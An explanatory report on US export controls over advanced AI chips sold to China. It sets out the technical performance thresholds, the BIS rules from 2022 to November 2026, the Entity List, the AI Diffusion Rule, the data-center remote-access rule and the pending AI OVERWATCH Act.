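# Export controls on advanced computing chips: the rules, the dispute over whether they work, and how students and early-career writers research them

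## Why advanced computing chips are subject to export controls

The United States restricts foreign sales of the chips that companies use to build and run advanced artificial intelligence. China is the main target. Since October 2022, anyone shipping the most powerful of these chips to a Chinese customer has needed permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. BIS has changed the terms of that permission repeatedly, most recently on November 19, 2026. The restrictions belong to a much older system of controls on goods with military uses, but civilian companies buy these chips by the tens of thousands.

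### What the chips do

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, to predict the next fragment of text, or token. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of the calculations do not depend on one another. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, can therefore do many thousands of them at once, whereas an ordinary processor works quickly through a few streams of varied instructions.

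Training sets a model's weights. The model predicts a token, and software compares the prediction with the real text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This happens over trillions of tokens. Inference, or running the model, uses the weights to produce answers without changing them. Training now includes a great deal of inference, because developers also train models by having them attempt problems and then adjusting the weights according to which attempts succeeded.

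One chip is not enough to train a large AI model. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text needs about six trillion trillion operations. An H100 in practice sustains about 400 trillion operations a second, so one would need about 500 years. Ten thousand chips, if they could stay synchronized, would finish in under three weeks. Training frontier models, the most capable at any given time, takes far more computing power.

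Running the same model takes much less arithmetic per answer, but memory limits how fast it runs. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 140 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80, so the operator has to split it across chips. The chips must also read the weights again for each new token. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts traditional memory at 25 gigabytes a second and modern high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers close to the processor, at 3.35 terabytes a second. Reading 140 gigabytes once takes 5.6 seconds at the lower speed and about 0.04 seconds at the higher. A chip can serve several users in one pass, but a service with millions of users still needs thousands of chips. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024),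 BIS called HBM critical to both training and inference at scale, and it now controls the memory as well as the chips.

### Who makes them

American companies dominate the design of AI chips. Nvidia and AMD sell theirs to other firms, while Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centers. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that Nvidia accounted for 67 percent of AI computing capacity across the major companies in the last quarter of 2025, Google for 18 percent and Amazon for 11 percent. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, had a small but growing share. These figures group capacity by the chips' designer, not by their owner or location. Chip designers depend on specialized software, chiefly from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and from Siemens EDA, which is part German and part American.

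A foundry then manufactures the chip. TSMC of Taiwan is the dominant foundry for AI chips and produces the leading designs of all four American companies. SMIC, the largest foundry in China, manufactures for Huawei. Three firms supply the memory. According to CSIS, SK Hynix of South Korea had 53 percent of the HBM market in 2023, Samsung, also of South Korea, had 38 percent, and the American firm Micron had 9 percent.

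Foundries and memory makers buy their chipmaking tools from a few suppliers, the five largest of which are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. The American Action Forum estimates that the United States accounted for 41 percent of the industry's value added in 2024, and Europe and Japan for 24 percent each. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it relies on Cymer, its subsidiary in California, for light sources.

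The supply chain becomes less concentrated toward its end. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta and American ones such as Dell and Supermicro mount the chips in servers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud businesses, but a data center can be built anywhere with enough electricity, and its owner can rent computing power to a customer on another continent.

The US government's leverage therefore lies mostly upstream in the supply chain. According to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal note on the first rules, those rules were possible because every high-end chip in the world had some American connection and China had no homemade substitute of equal quality. However, an American connection does not always give the US government direct control. TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML are foreign companies, and the US government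 restricts their exports either by agreement with their governments or by claiming jurisdiction over goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

The same concentration explains why officials chose to control chips rather than the other ingredients of AI. The American Action Forum points out that China has advantages in data, manufacturing capacity and people. Computing power is one of the few inputs that is both scarce and controllable through a supply chain. Chips are also physical objects that sellers can count and customs officers can stop, unlike ideas for better training methods.

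### Exports, reexports and licenses

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on August 13, 2018 as part of the annual defense bill. An earlier law, from 1979, had expired, and presidents had kept the regulations in force under emergency powers. The Congressional Research Service (2019) described the new Act as a permanent basis for controlling "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. An AI chip is clearly dual-use, since the same processor can serve a shopping site or a weapons laboratory.

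Congress defined the basic terms broadly, in what is now a chapter of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2020). If Nvidia ships a server from California to Singapore, that is an export. If the buyer sends it on to Malaysia, that is a reexport, and U.S. law still applies although the second shipment never touches American soil. A change of user or use within Malaysia is an "in-country transfer". An export can also take place inside the United States. An engineer in Texas who shows controlled technology to a colleague who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident has generally exported it. Renting out time on a chip doesn't fit neatly into any of these definitions, because the chip stays where it is, and the November 2026 rule addresses the practice through the chips that go into the data center.

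A license is BIS's permission for a particular export. An applicant's chances depend largely on the review policy, which BIS announces in advance. Applicants can expect approval under a presumption of approval and refusal under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. The policy also affects whether sellers apply at all. When BIS moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it predicted about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

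Other agencies help BIS set export controls. Officials from the departments of State, Defense and Energy sit with Commerce on the committee that decides additions to the Entity List, the register of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. The agency's announcement of the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general.) BIS can act quickly because the 2018 Act exempts its rules from the usual requirement of advance public notice and comment. It often issues an "interim final rule", which has legal force before the public has commented on it. This partly explains how the chip rules could change so often in four years.

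The Act does not settle how strict the controls should be. In the U.S. Code's statement of policy, Congress directed the government to preserve American military superiority and to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" after fully considering their effect on the economy. It tied national security to American companies' ability to compete in global markets, and said that controls imposed by one country alone on items widely available elsewhere are generally less effective. People who want tighter chip rules and people who want looser ones can therefore both cite the statute accurately.

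### What the controls are for

Officials have given several aims for the controls since 2022, and each needs a different measure of success. The same chip sale or Chinese AI model can count as a success for one aim and a failure for another.

BIS's most consistently stated aim is to deny military uses of the chips. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the agency said that China used advanced chips to produce weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it added electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and facial-recognition surveillance. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told reporters that the controls protect technologies with "clear national security or human rights implications", according to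 Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023).

Controls aimed at China's military succeed if they deprive its armed forces and security services of computing power they would otherwise have, which outsiders can hardly observe. Because an army may need only a small share of a country's chips, a rule that cut Chinese purchases by nine-tenths might still fail. A rule that let civilian firms buy freely could succeed if the chips and the models built with them stayed out of military hands, but US officials doubt that they would. They cite "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of moving technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. The risk that civilian firms' chips or models will reach the military is the main argument for restricting the whole country and not just military buyers.

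A broader aim is to slow Chinese AI in general. The law firm Baker McKenzie found a concern with frontier AI in the official explanations of the October 2023 rules, and in December 2024 BIS listed "slowing the PRC's development of advanced AI" as a primary objective, citing the future of warfare. This effect cannot be measured directly, because nobody can observe the models that Chinese companies would have built with free access to American chips. The controls could have slowed Chinese AI even if a Chinese model is excellent, and a lag of some months might have existed without them.

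BIS also had a second objective, to impair China's development of its own chip industry. Progress toward it is measured by how many advanced chips China makes and how good they are. The two objectives can conflict. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* summarizes the argument of critics of the first restrictions, who said that Chinese designers had been unable to win customers from Nvidia and AMD and that a ban would give them the revenue and scale they lacked. If so, a measure that slows Chinese AI today could strengthen Chinese chipmaking later.

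The controls are also meant to maintain the American lead over China. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he replaced that standard with "as large of a lead as possible". BIS used the same phrase a month later when it briefed the public on the first rules (Arnold & Porter, *US Government Expands Export Controls*, 2022). Unlike a lead of a couple of generations, this goal has no point at which a government could say it had been met. The lead can also grow while China advances quickly, if American companies advance faster, and it can shrink for reasons that have nothing to do with chips.

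The Trump administration still talks about leadership, but in more commercial terms. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS spoke of maintaining "global AI dominance", and its November 2026 announcement committed the country to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology. If leading means that the rest of the world builds on American hardware, then market share is a measure of the lead, and a sale to a Chinese company might count as a gain. By Sullivan's standard, the same sale is a loss unless it somehow speeds up American progress more than Chinese progress. Much of the dispute over whether to sell chips to China depends on which kind of lead an advocate means.

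### The sequence of rules

BIS restricted individual companies before it issued general rules. These restrictions became public on September 1, 2022 and, according to CSIS, stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China.

- October 7, 2022: BIS restricts China's access to advanced computing chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools.
- October 17, 2023: BIS redefines which chips it restricts and extends the controls to more countries and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
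- December 2, 2024: BIS adds controls on HBM and on more chipmaking tools, and puts 140 organizations on the Entity List.
- January 15, 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as a tiered, worldwide licensing system.
- May 13, 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it.
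- January 15, 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips.
- November 19, 2026: a rule on remote access to chips in data centers takes effect and, as Morrison Foerster notes, formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The subject attracts new writers because the rules are public and the main questions about them are unsettled. Vaughan and Feng were master's students when they published their analysis, *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse* (2022), one week after the first rules came out.

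## How the rules decide which chips may be sold to China

An exporter who wants to send an AI chip to China first checks whether the chip is on the US control list and whether its listing requires a license for China. The exporter then checks everyone involved in the sale against the Entity List. If either check shows that a license is required, the sale depends on whether BIS grants it. The control-list check is mostly arithmetic that anyone can do with the manufacturer's datasheet. Whether BIS grants a license is a matter of policy, which has changed far more since early 2025 than the control-list calculation has.

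### The performance score

BIS sorts the goods it controls into numbered entries. The entry for advanced computing chips is 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods rather than software or know-how. Paragraph a covers the most powerful chips, paragraph b covers somewhat weaker ones, and paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory. Another entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain such chips, so a seller can't avoid the rule by shipping the chips inside a server.

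A chip's place in the entry depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2, and the result is usually the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Many AI chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so they get the same score at either length. A chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

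The technical notes largely prevent sellers from choosing a convenient figure. If the score differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts, and the seller must add up all the processing units on the chip. The seller must also use the speed for "dense" matrices, not the "sparse" speed that chipmakers often advertise. The sparse speed assumes that the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation, and on Nvidia's recent data-center chips it is twice the dense speed.

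Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits with sparsity, or about 989 trillion without it. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits, the datasheet lists 3,958 trillion with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without it, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives the same TPP. The H100's TPP is therefore more than three times the threshold. The calculation uses the chip's theoretical peak speed, not the speed it sustains in real training, which is less than half the peak.

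### The link-speed test and the A800 and H800

The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, used the same figure of 4,800 but added a condition. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the entry covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The condition made sense because the thousands of chips in a large training run have to keep passing intermediate results to one another. In the rule's background section, BIS (2022) also dwelt on China's progress toward exascale supercomputers, which depend on fast links too.

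BIS seems to have set the thresholds to cover the A100, then Nvidia's most widely used AI chip. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

The entry covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could legally keep selling to China by reducing link speed alone. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the H100 with links slower than the usual 900 gigabytes a second. For AI work, both chips kept the full arithmetic speed of the originals. Slower links make a large training run less efficient, but engineers can hide part of the delay by having chips compute while data is in transit. BIS came to think that the change made little difference. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence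 Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it recalled learning that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

### The October 2023 answer

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the entry (National Law Review, 2023), so a TPP of 4,800 or more was enough on its own to bring a chip under control. The A800 and H800 became controlled when the new test took effect.

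Sellers could also evade a rule based only on TPP by offering smaller chips and letting customers buy more of them. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Paragraph a now also covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

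For example, the H100's silicon measures 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so paragraph a would cover it. Nvidia would have to cut the design into tenths to bring each chip's TPP under 1,600. Customers would then need ten chips, wired together, to replace one H100.

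Paragraph b covers chips that are slightly weaker or less dense. These have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The 2023 rule created a license exception for these chips. The seller notifies BIS before shipping to China and can go ahead without a license if the agencies reviewing the notice raise no objection within 25 days.

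BIS was less strict with chips for home computers. The entry excludes any chip that is not designed or marketed for data centers and has a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300, so the exclusion did not cover it, although a seller could still use the notification route. Nvidia soon released a slightly slower version for China.

The table applies both tests to Nvidia's data-center chips. The H200 and H20 came out after the 2023 rule, so their results under the 2022 test are hypothetical.

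| Chip | Trillion operations a second (16-bit, dense) | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Covered by October 2022 test? | Covered by October 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
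| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit just within the new limits. Its TPP is 32 points short of the 2,400 at which paragraph b would cover it. Below 2,400, paragraph b applies only at a density of 3.2 or more, and the H20's density is 2.9. Nvidia kept the density down by using the H100's full-sized piece of silicon with most of the arithmetic capacity switched off. A chip with the same TPP on less than 740 square millimeters of silicon would have needed a license or a notification. Because of the density test, Nvidia had to use as much silicon as in an H100 for a chip with 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed.

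Neither TPP nor density accounts for memory. The H20 reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. The H20 was therefore weak for training models but fairly good for running them.

### The H20 letter and the revenue share

The seller of a chip that falls under paragraph a files a license application describing the chip, the buyer and the intended use. From October 2022, BIS reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial. The 2023 rule applied the presumption to all of Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered there, wherever they operate. None of this affected the H20, because Nvidia needed no license to sell it.

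BIS closed the gap in April 2025 without changing the formula. It can require a license for particular products by sending the company a letter, as it did with Nvidia and AMD in 2022, before the first general rule. On April 9, the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a license for China, according to the company's disclosure to investors a few days later. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in inventory and commitments.

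The restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured the company it would grant licenses. In August President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the payment but had not published a regulation requiring it.

The revenue share was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging a fee in connection with a license application. A company that pays to obtain a license is not paying voluntarily in any ordinary sense, though supporters could describe the payment that way. The next arrangement used an import tariff instead, which avoids at least the most obvious form of the problem.

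### The January 2026 rule for H200-class chips

According to JD Supra (2026), President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that his administration would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee. Both are much stronger than the H20. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, which gives it about 6.7 times the H20's TPP, and it has faster memory than both the H100 and the H20.

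The rule that followed in January 2026 did not change the 3A090 thresholds, so an H200 still needs a license for China. It changed how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application. A chip can qualify for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A chip that exceeds either limit stays under the presumption of denial.

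The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and reads memory at about 4,800 gigabytes a second, well below both ceilings. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of roughly 20,900, just under the ceiling. It reads memory at 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both ceilings, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory speed of about 8,000 gigabytes a second. The rules now limit memory speed, which the formula ignored when Nvidia designed the H20. Applicants must also report link speed, which the rules do not limit.

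A qualifying chip gets case-by-case review only if the seller also certifies a number of facts about the sale.

**Volume.** Exports of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The rule's introduction measures this by shipments of the product, while the regulation itself uses aggregate TPP. The two measures are equivalent for a single model but could diverge if BIS pooled several models. The count is cumulative from the chip's first sale. If American customers had received a million H200s since launch, half a million could go to China, and the allowance would grow with further American sales. Read literally, the limit also excludes any chip made only for China, as the H800 and H20 were, because it would have no American shipments to count. This would be a change from 2022 and 2023, when chip companies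 typically responded to a new threshold by designing a special model for China.

**American supply.** The seller must show that the exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States. The exports also must not use foundry capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American users.

An independent laboratory must confirm the specifications of the chips in each shipment before export. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch.

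**The buyer.** The seller certifies that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describes the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers, and lists any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must also verify that the buyer will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

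Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. A laboratory can measure memory bandwidth, and Nvidia knows how many H200s it has sold in America. But once the chips are in a Chinese data center, the seller relies largely on the customer to say who is using them. BIS has reserved the right to confirm the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but did not explain how it would do so inside China.

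In a BIS press release (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the agency, gave the commercial reason for the change, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. Exports from other countries remain under a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so a seller who wants the easier review has to bring them to the United States before sending them to China. This lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff that the president imposed on imports of certain advanced chips in the same week as the new policy. He exempted chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses, so the tariff mainly targets chips passing through to foreign buyers.

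Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) described the tariff as having the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule. In fact its bands are much narrower. The tariff text, as reposted by GOMSA (2026), applies to chips in either of two ranges:

- a TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500, with memory bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 gigabytes a second;
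- a TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with memory bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 gigabytes a second.

The H200 falls in the lower range and the MI325X in the upper one. The H100 falls in neither because its memory is too slow, although it is below both ceilings in the licensing rule. The ranges look like a way to tax the H200 and MI325X without naming them.

### What the Entity List adds

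The performance thresholds depend on the chip and the destination country, while the Entity List restricts specific customers. For many listed organizations, BIS requires a license for everything subject to US export rules, including chips far too weak for 3A090 to cover, which an unlisted Chinese company could buy freely. Under the January 2026 policy, a sale qualifies for case-by-case review only if no listed organization is a party to it or will have remote access to the chips.

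The list matters in a different way for Chinese companies that design their own AI chips, which have little need to buy an H200 but do need a foundry. In October 2023, BIS listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, with a designation known as "footnote 4". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that a foundry needs a BIS license before sending these designers the chips it has made for them. Foundries outside the United States also need the license if they use American technology. In January 2025, BIS added 16 more entities, 14 under China and two under Singapore, in a rule aimed at foundry customers.

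New and unlisted designers remain a problem because a foundry may not know how powerful their chips will be. The TPP formula works well for an H100, whose specifications are public. But a designer who wants to evade the rules can understate a chip's score, and its contract may prevent the foundry from examining the design file. In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. By January 2025 it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds, and that a customer could have another company package its chips into something more powerful after they left the foundry. Foundries must therefore now presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a unless an approved designer or packaging company, or some other permitted check, shows otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November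 2026 rule narrowed the ways around that presumption.

Another weakness of a list of names is that a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put the rule on hold that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the pause until January 10, 2027. For now, exporters must treat ownership by a listed company as a warning sign, but ownership alone does not trigger the license requirement. The gap is smaller for the most powerful chips, which need a license for any buyer in China.

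### The AI OVERWATCH Act

BIS moved the H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review with a single rule that took effect the day it was published. Many members of Congress disliked both the decision and how easily the administration had made it. In December 2025 Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a role similar to its role in arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and other adversaries, and lawmakers would have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026.

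That power may be limited, because the president can veto a joint resolution. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. Review would still force the administration to disclose and defend planned sales.

By December 2026 the bill also contained an outright ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The ban as described would not cover the H200, which is a generation older. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed to attach the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a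 defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of passing than one standing alone.

The Swedish outlet Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that negotiators released the text late on December 8. It was to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), also drawing on Bloomberg, said Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. As of those reports, the bill was not law. Unless it becomes law, only the presumption of denial keeps Blackwell chips from Chinese buyers, and BIS could lift that presumption as quickly as it did for the H200.

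## How the rules reach other countries and rented computing power

Many of Nvidia's AI chips never pass through the United States. They go from a foundry in Taiwan to a server maker and then straight to a data center in, say, Malaysia. The US government claims authority over such sales because of how the chips are made. Since 2023 it has also considered where the buyer's parent company is headquartered, and since November 2026 it has considered whom the data center serves.

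### A chip made in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover goods in the United States and American goods anywhere. They also cover a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. Below that share, known as the de minimis level, the regulations generally don't cover a foreign product. A chip made in a TSMC factory may have no American parts, which would put it below that level.

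US law reaches that chip through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made good if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Almost every advanced chip qualifies, because designers and foundries rely on American software and chipmaking tools. Foreign companies have a strong reason to comply, since BIS can cut off their access to that software and those tools.

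The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, but it mattered little to chipmakers until 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote it to stop foreign foundries from supplying Huawei. BIS wrote a version for advanced computing chips in October 2022, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the rule to more chipmaking tools.

A chip can be subject to US rules without needing a license. From 2023, sellers needed a license to export H100s to a few dozen countries, including China but not Malaysia. A sale to Malaysia required a license only if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which includes China. BIS added this headquarters test because Chinese companies could otherwise buy through foreign subsidiaries.

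The test left an obvious gap for rented chips. A seller needed a license to sell 5,000 H100s to the Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, but apparently not to sell them to a Malaysian company that would rent them to ByteDance. ByteDance's engineers in Beijing could then send their code and data over the internet, train a model on chips that never left Malaysia and download the finished weights.

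### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export advanced chips to any country and made exceptions according to three tiers of countries.

The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and the other arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. BIS set caps for the more than a hundred countries in between, including Singapore, Malaysia, India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland.

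The basic cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year needed no license and did not count toward the cap. Companies that passed a security review could far exceed the cap. An approved American cloud company could place up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country if it kept at least half in the United States. An approved local company could have the equivalent of up to about 320,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027.

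The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run it without paying to train it, so a limit on chips achieves less if the weights can be exported freely. BIS covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times the total for the 70-billion-weight model described earlier. It exempted models whose developers had already published the weights.

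Nvidia and Oracle criticized the rule before it was published. They argued that quotas would send middle-tier customers to Chinese suppliers and that the system was too complicated to run. The European Commission objected that the tiers divided the European Union, since 17 of its 27 members were in the middle tier. When the Trump administration abandoned the rule, it similarly complained that the rule hurt innovation and offended partners.

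Supporters reasonably replied that the commercial objection assumed Chinese suppliers had good chips to spare. The diplomatic objection was harder to answer, because Poland, a NATO member, ranked below Ireland, which is neutral, and BIS never published a convincing reason.

BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so anyone who looked up the license requirement for an H100 in early 2026 would still have found that it applied worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster, companies were also unsure about the parts of the rule that only restated older guidance.

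The November 2026 rule finally removed the worldwide license requirement, the caps and the entry for model weights. It kept the widest version of the foreign direct product rule, however, so US jurisdiction still follows an advanced chip to any country, even where no license is necessary. (In June 2026 the administration separately put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Techdirt reported that the company shut down access to both, but Anthropic's November 2026 release notice lists a successor, Fable 5.2, as generally available.)

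### The November 2026 rule on data centers

By August 2026, BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, linked the review to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had drawn attention to the practice. That month, a headline in Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the planned replacement a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". Like the AI diffusion rule, the new rule requires licenses for countries that are neither allies nor adversaries, but it has no caps or tiers and does not cover model weights.

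BIS released the text on November 16, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned four days earlier after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Huang has since returned to the job. Stan also quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

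**What needs a license.** The main provision, a new section of the regulations numbered 744.24, controls exports of chips rather than renting as such. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Group D:5 or Macau. The requirement covers data centers in any foreign country and includes indirect access, so adding a reseller between the owner and the Chinese customer makes no difference. The section applies to the chips in entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The de minimis exception does not apply, so an exporter cannot avoid the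 section by building the chips into a foreign server.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. As a result, a Chinese company that wants Nvidia's B200 chips in Shanghai faces a presumption of denial, while a Japanese data center that wants to rent the same chips to that company gets a more open review.

**The threshold.** A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, meaning the scores of all the chips added together. For the H100:

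12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. A cluster of 758 H100s draws roughly one megawatt, while large AI data centers now draw hundreds of megawatts. At the sustained speed assumed earlier, the cluster would need about eight months to train the 70-billion-weight model. A cluster below the threshold is therefore enough for a university group or a small company, but not for anyone trying to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The threshold is less than half of the computing power that the Diffusion Rule let a single company in a middle-tier country buy each year without a license.

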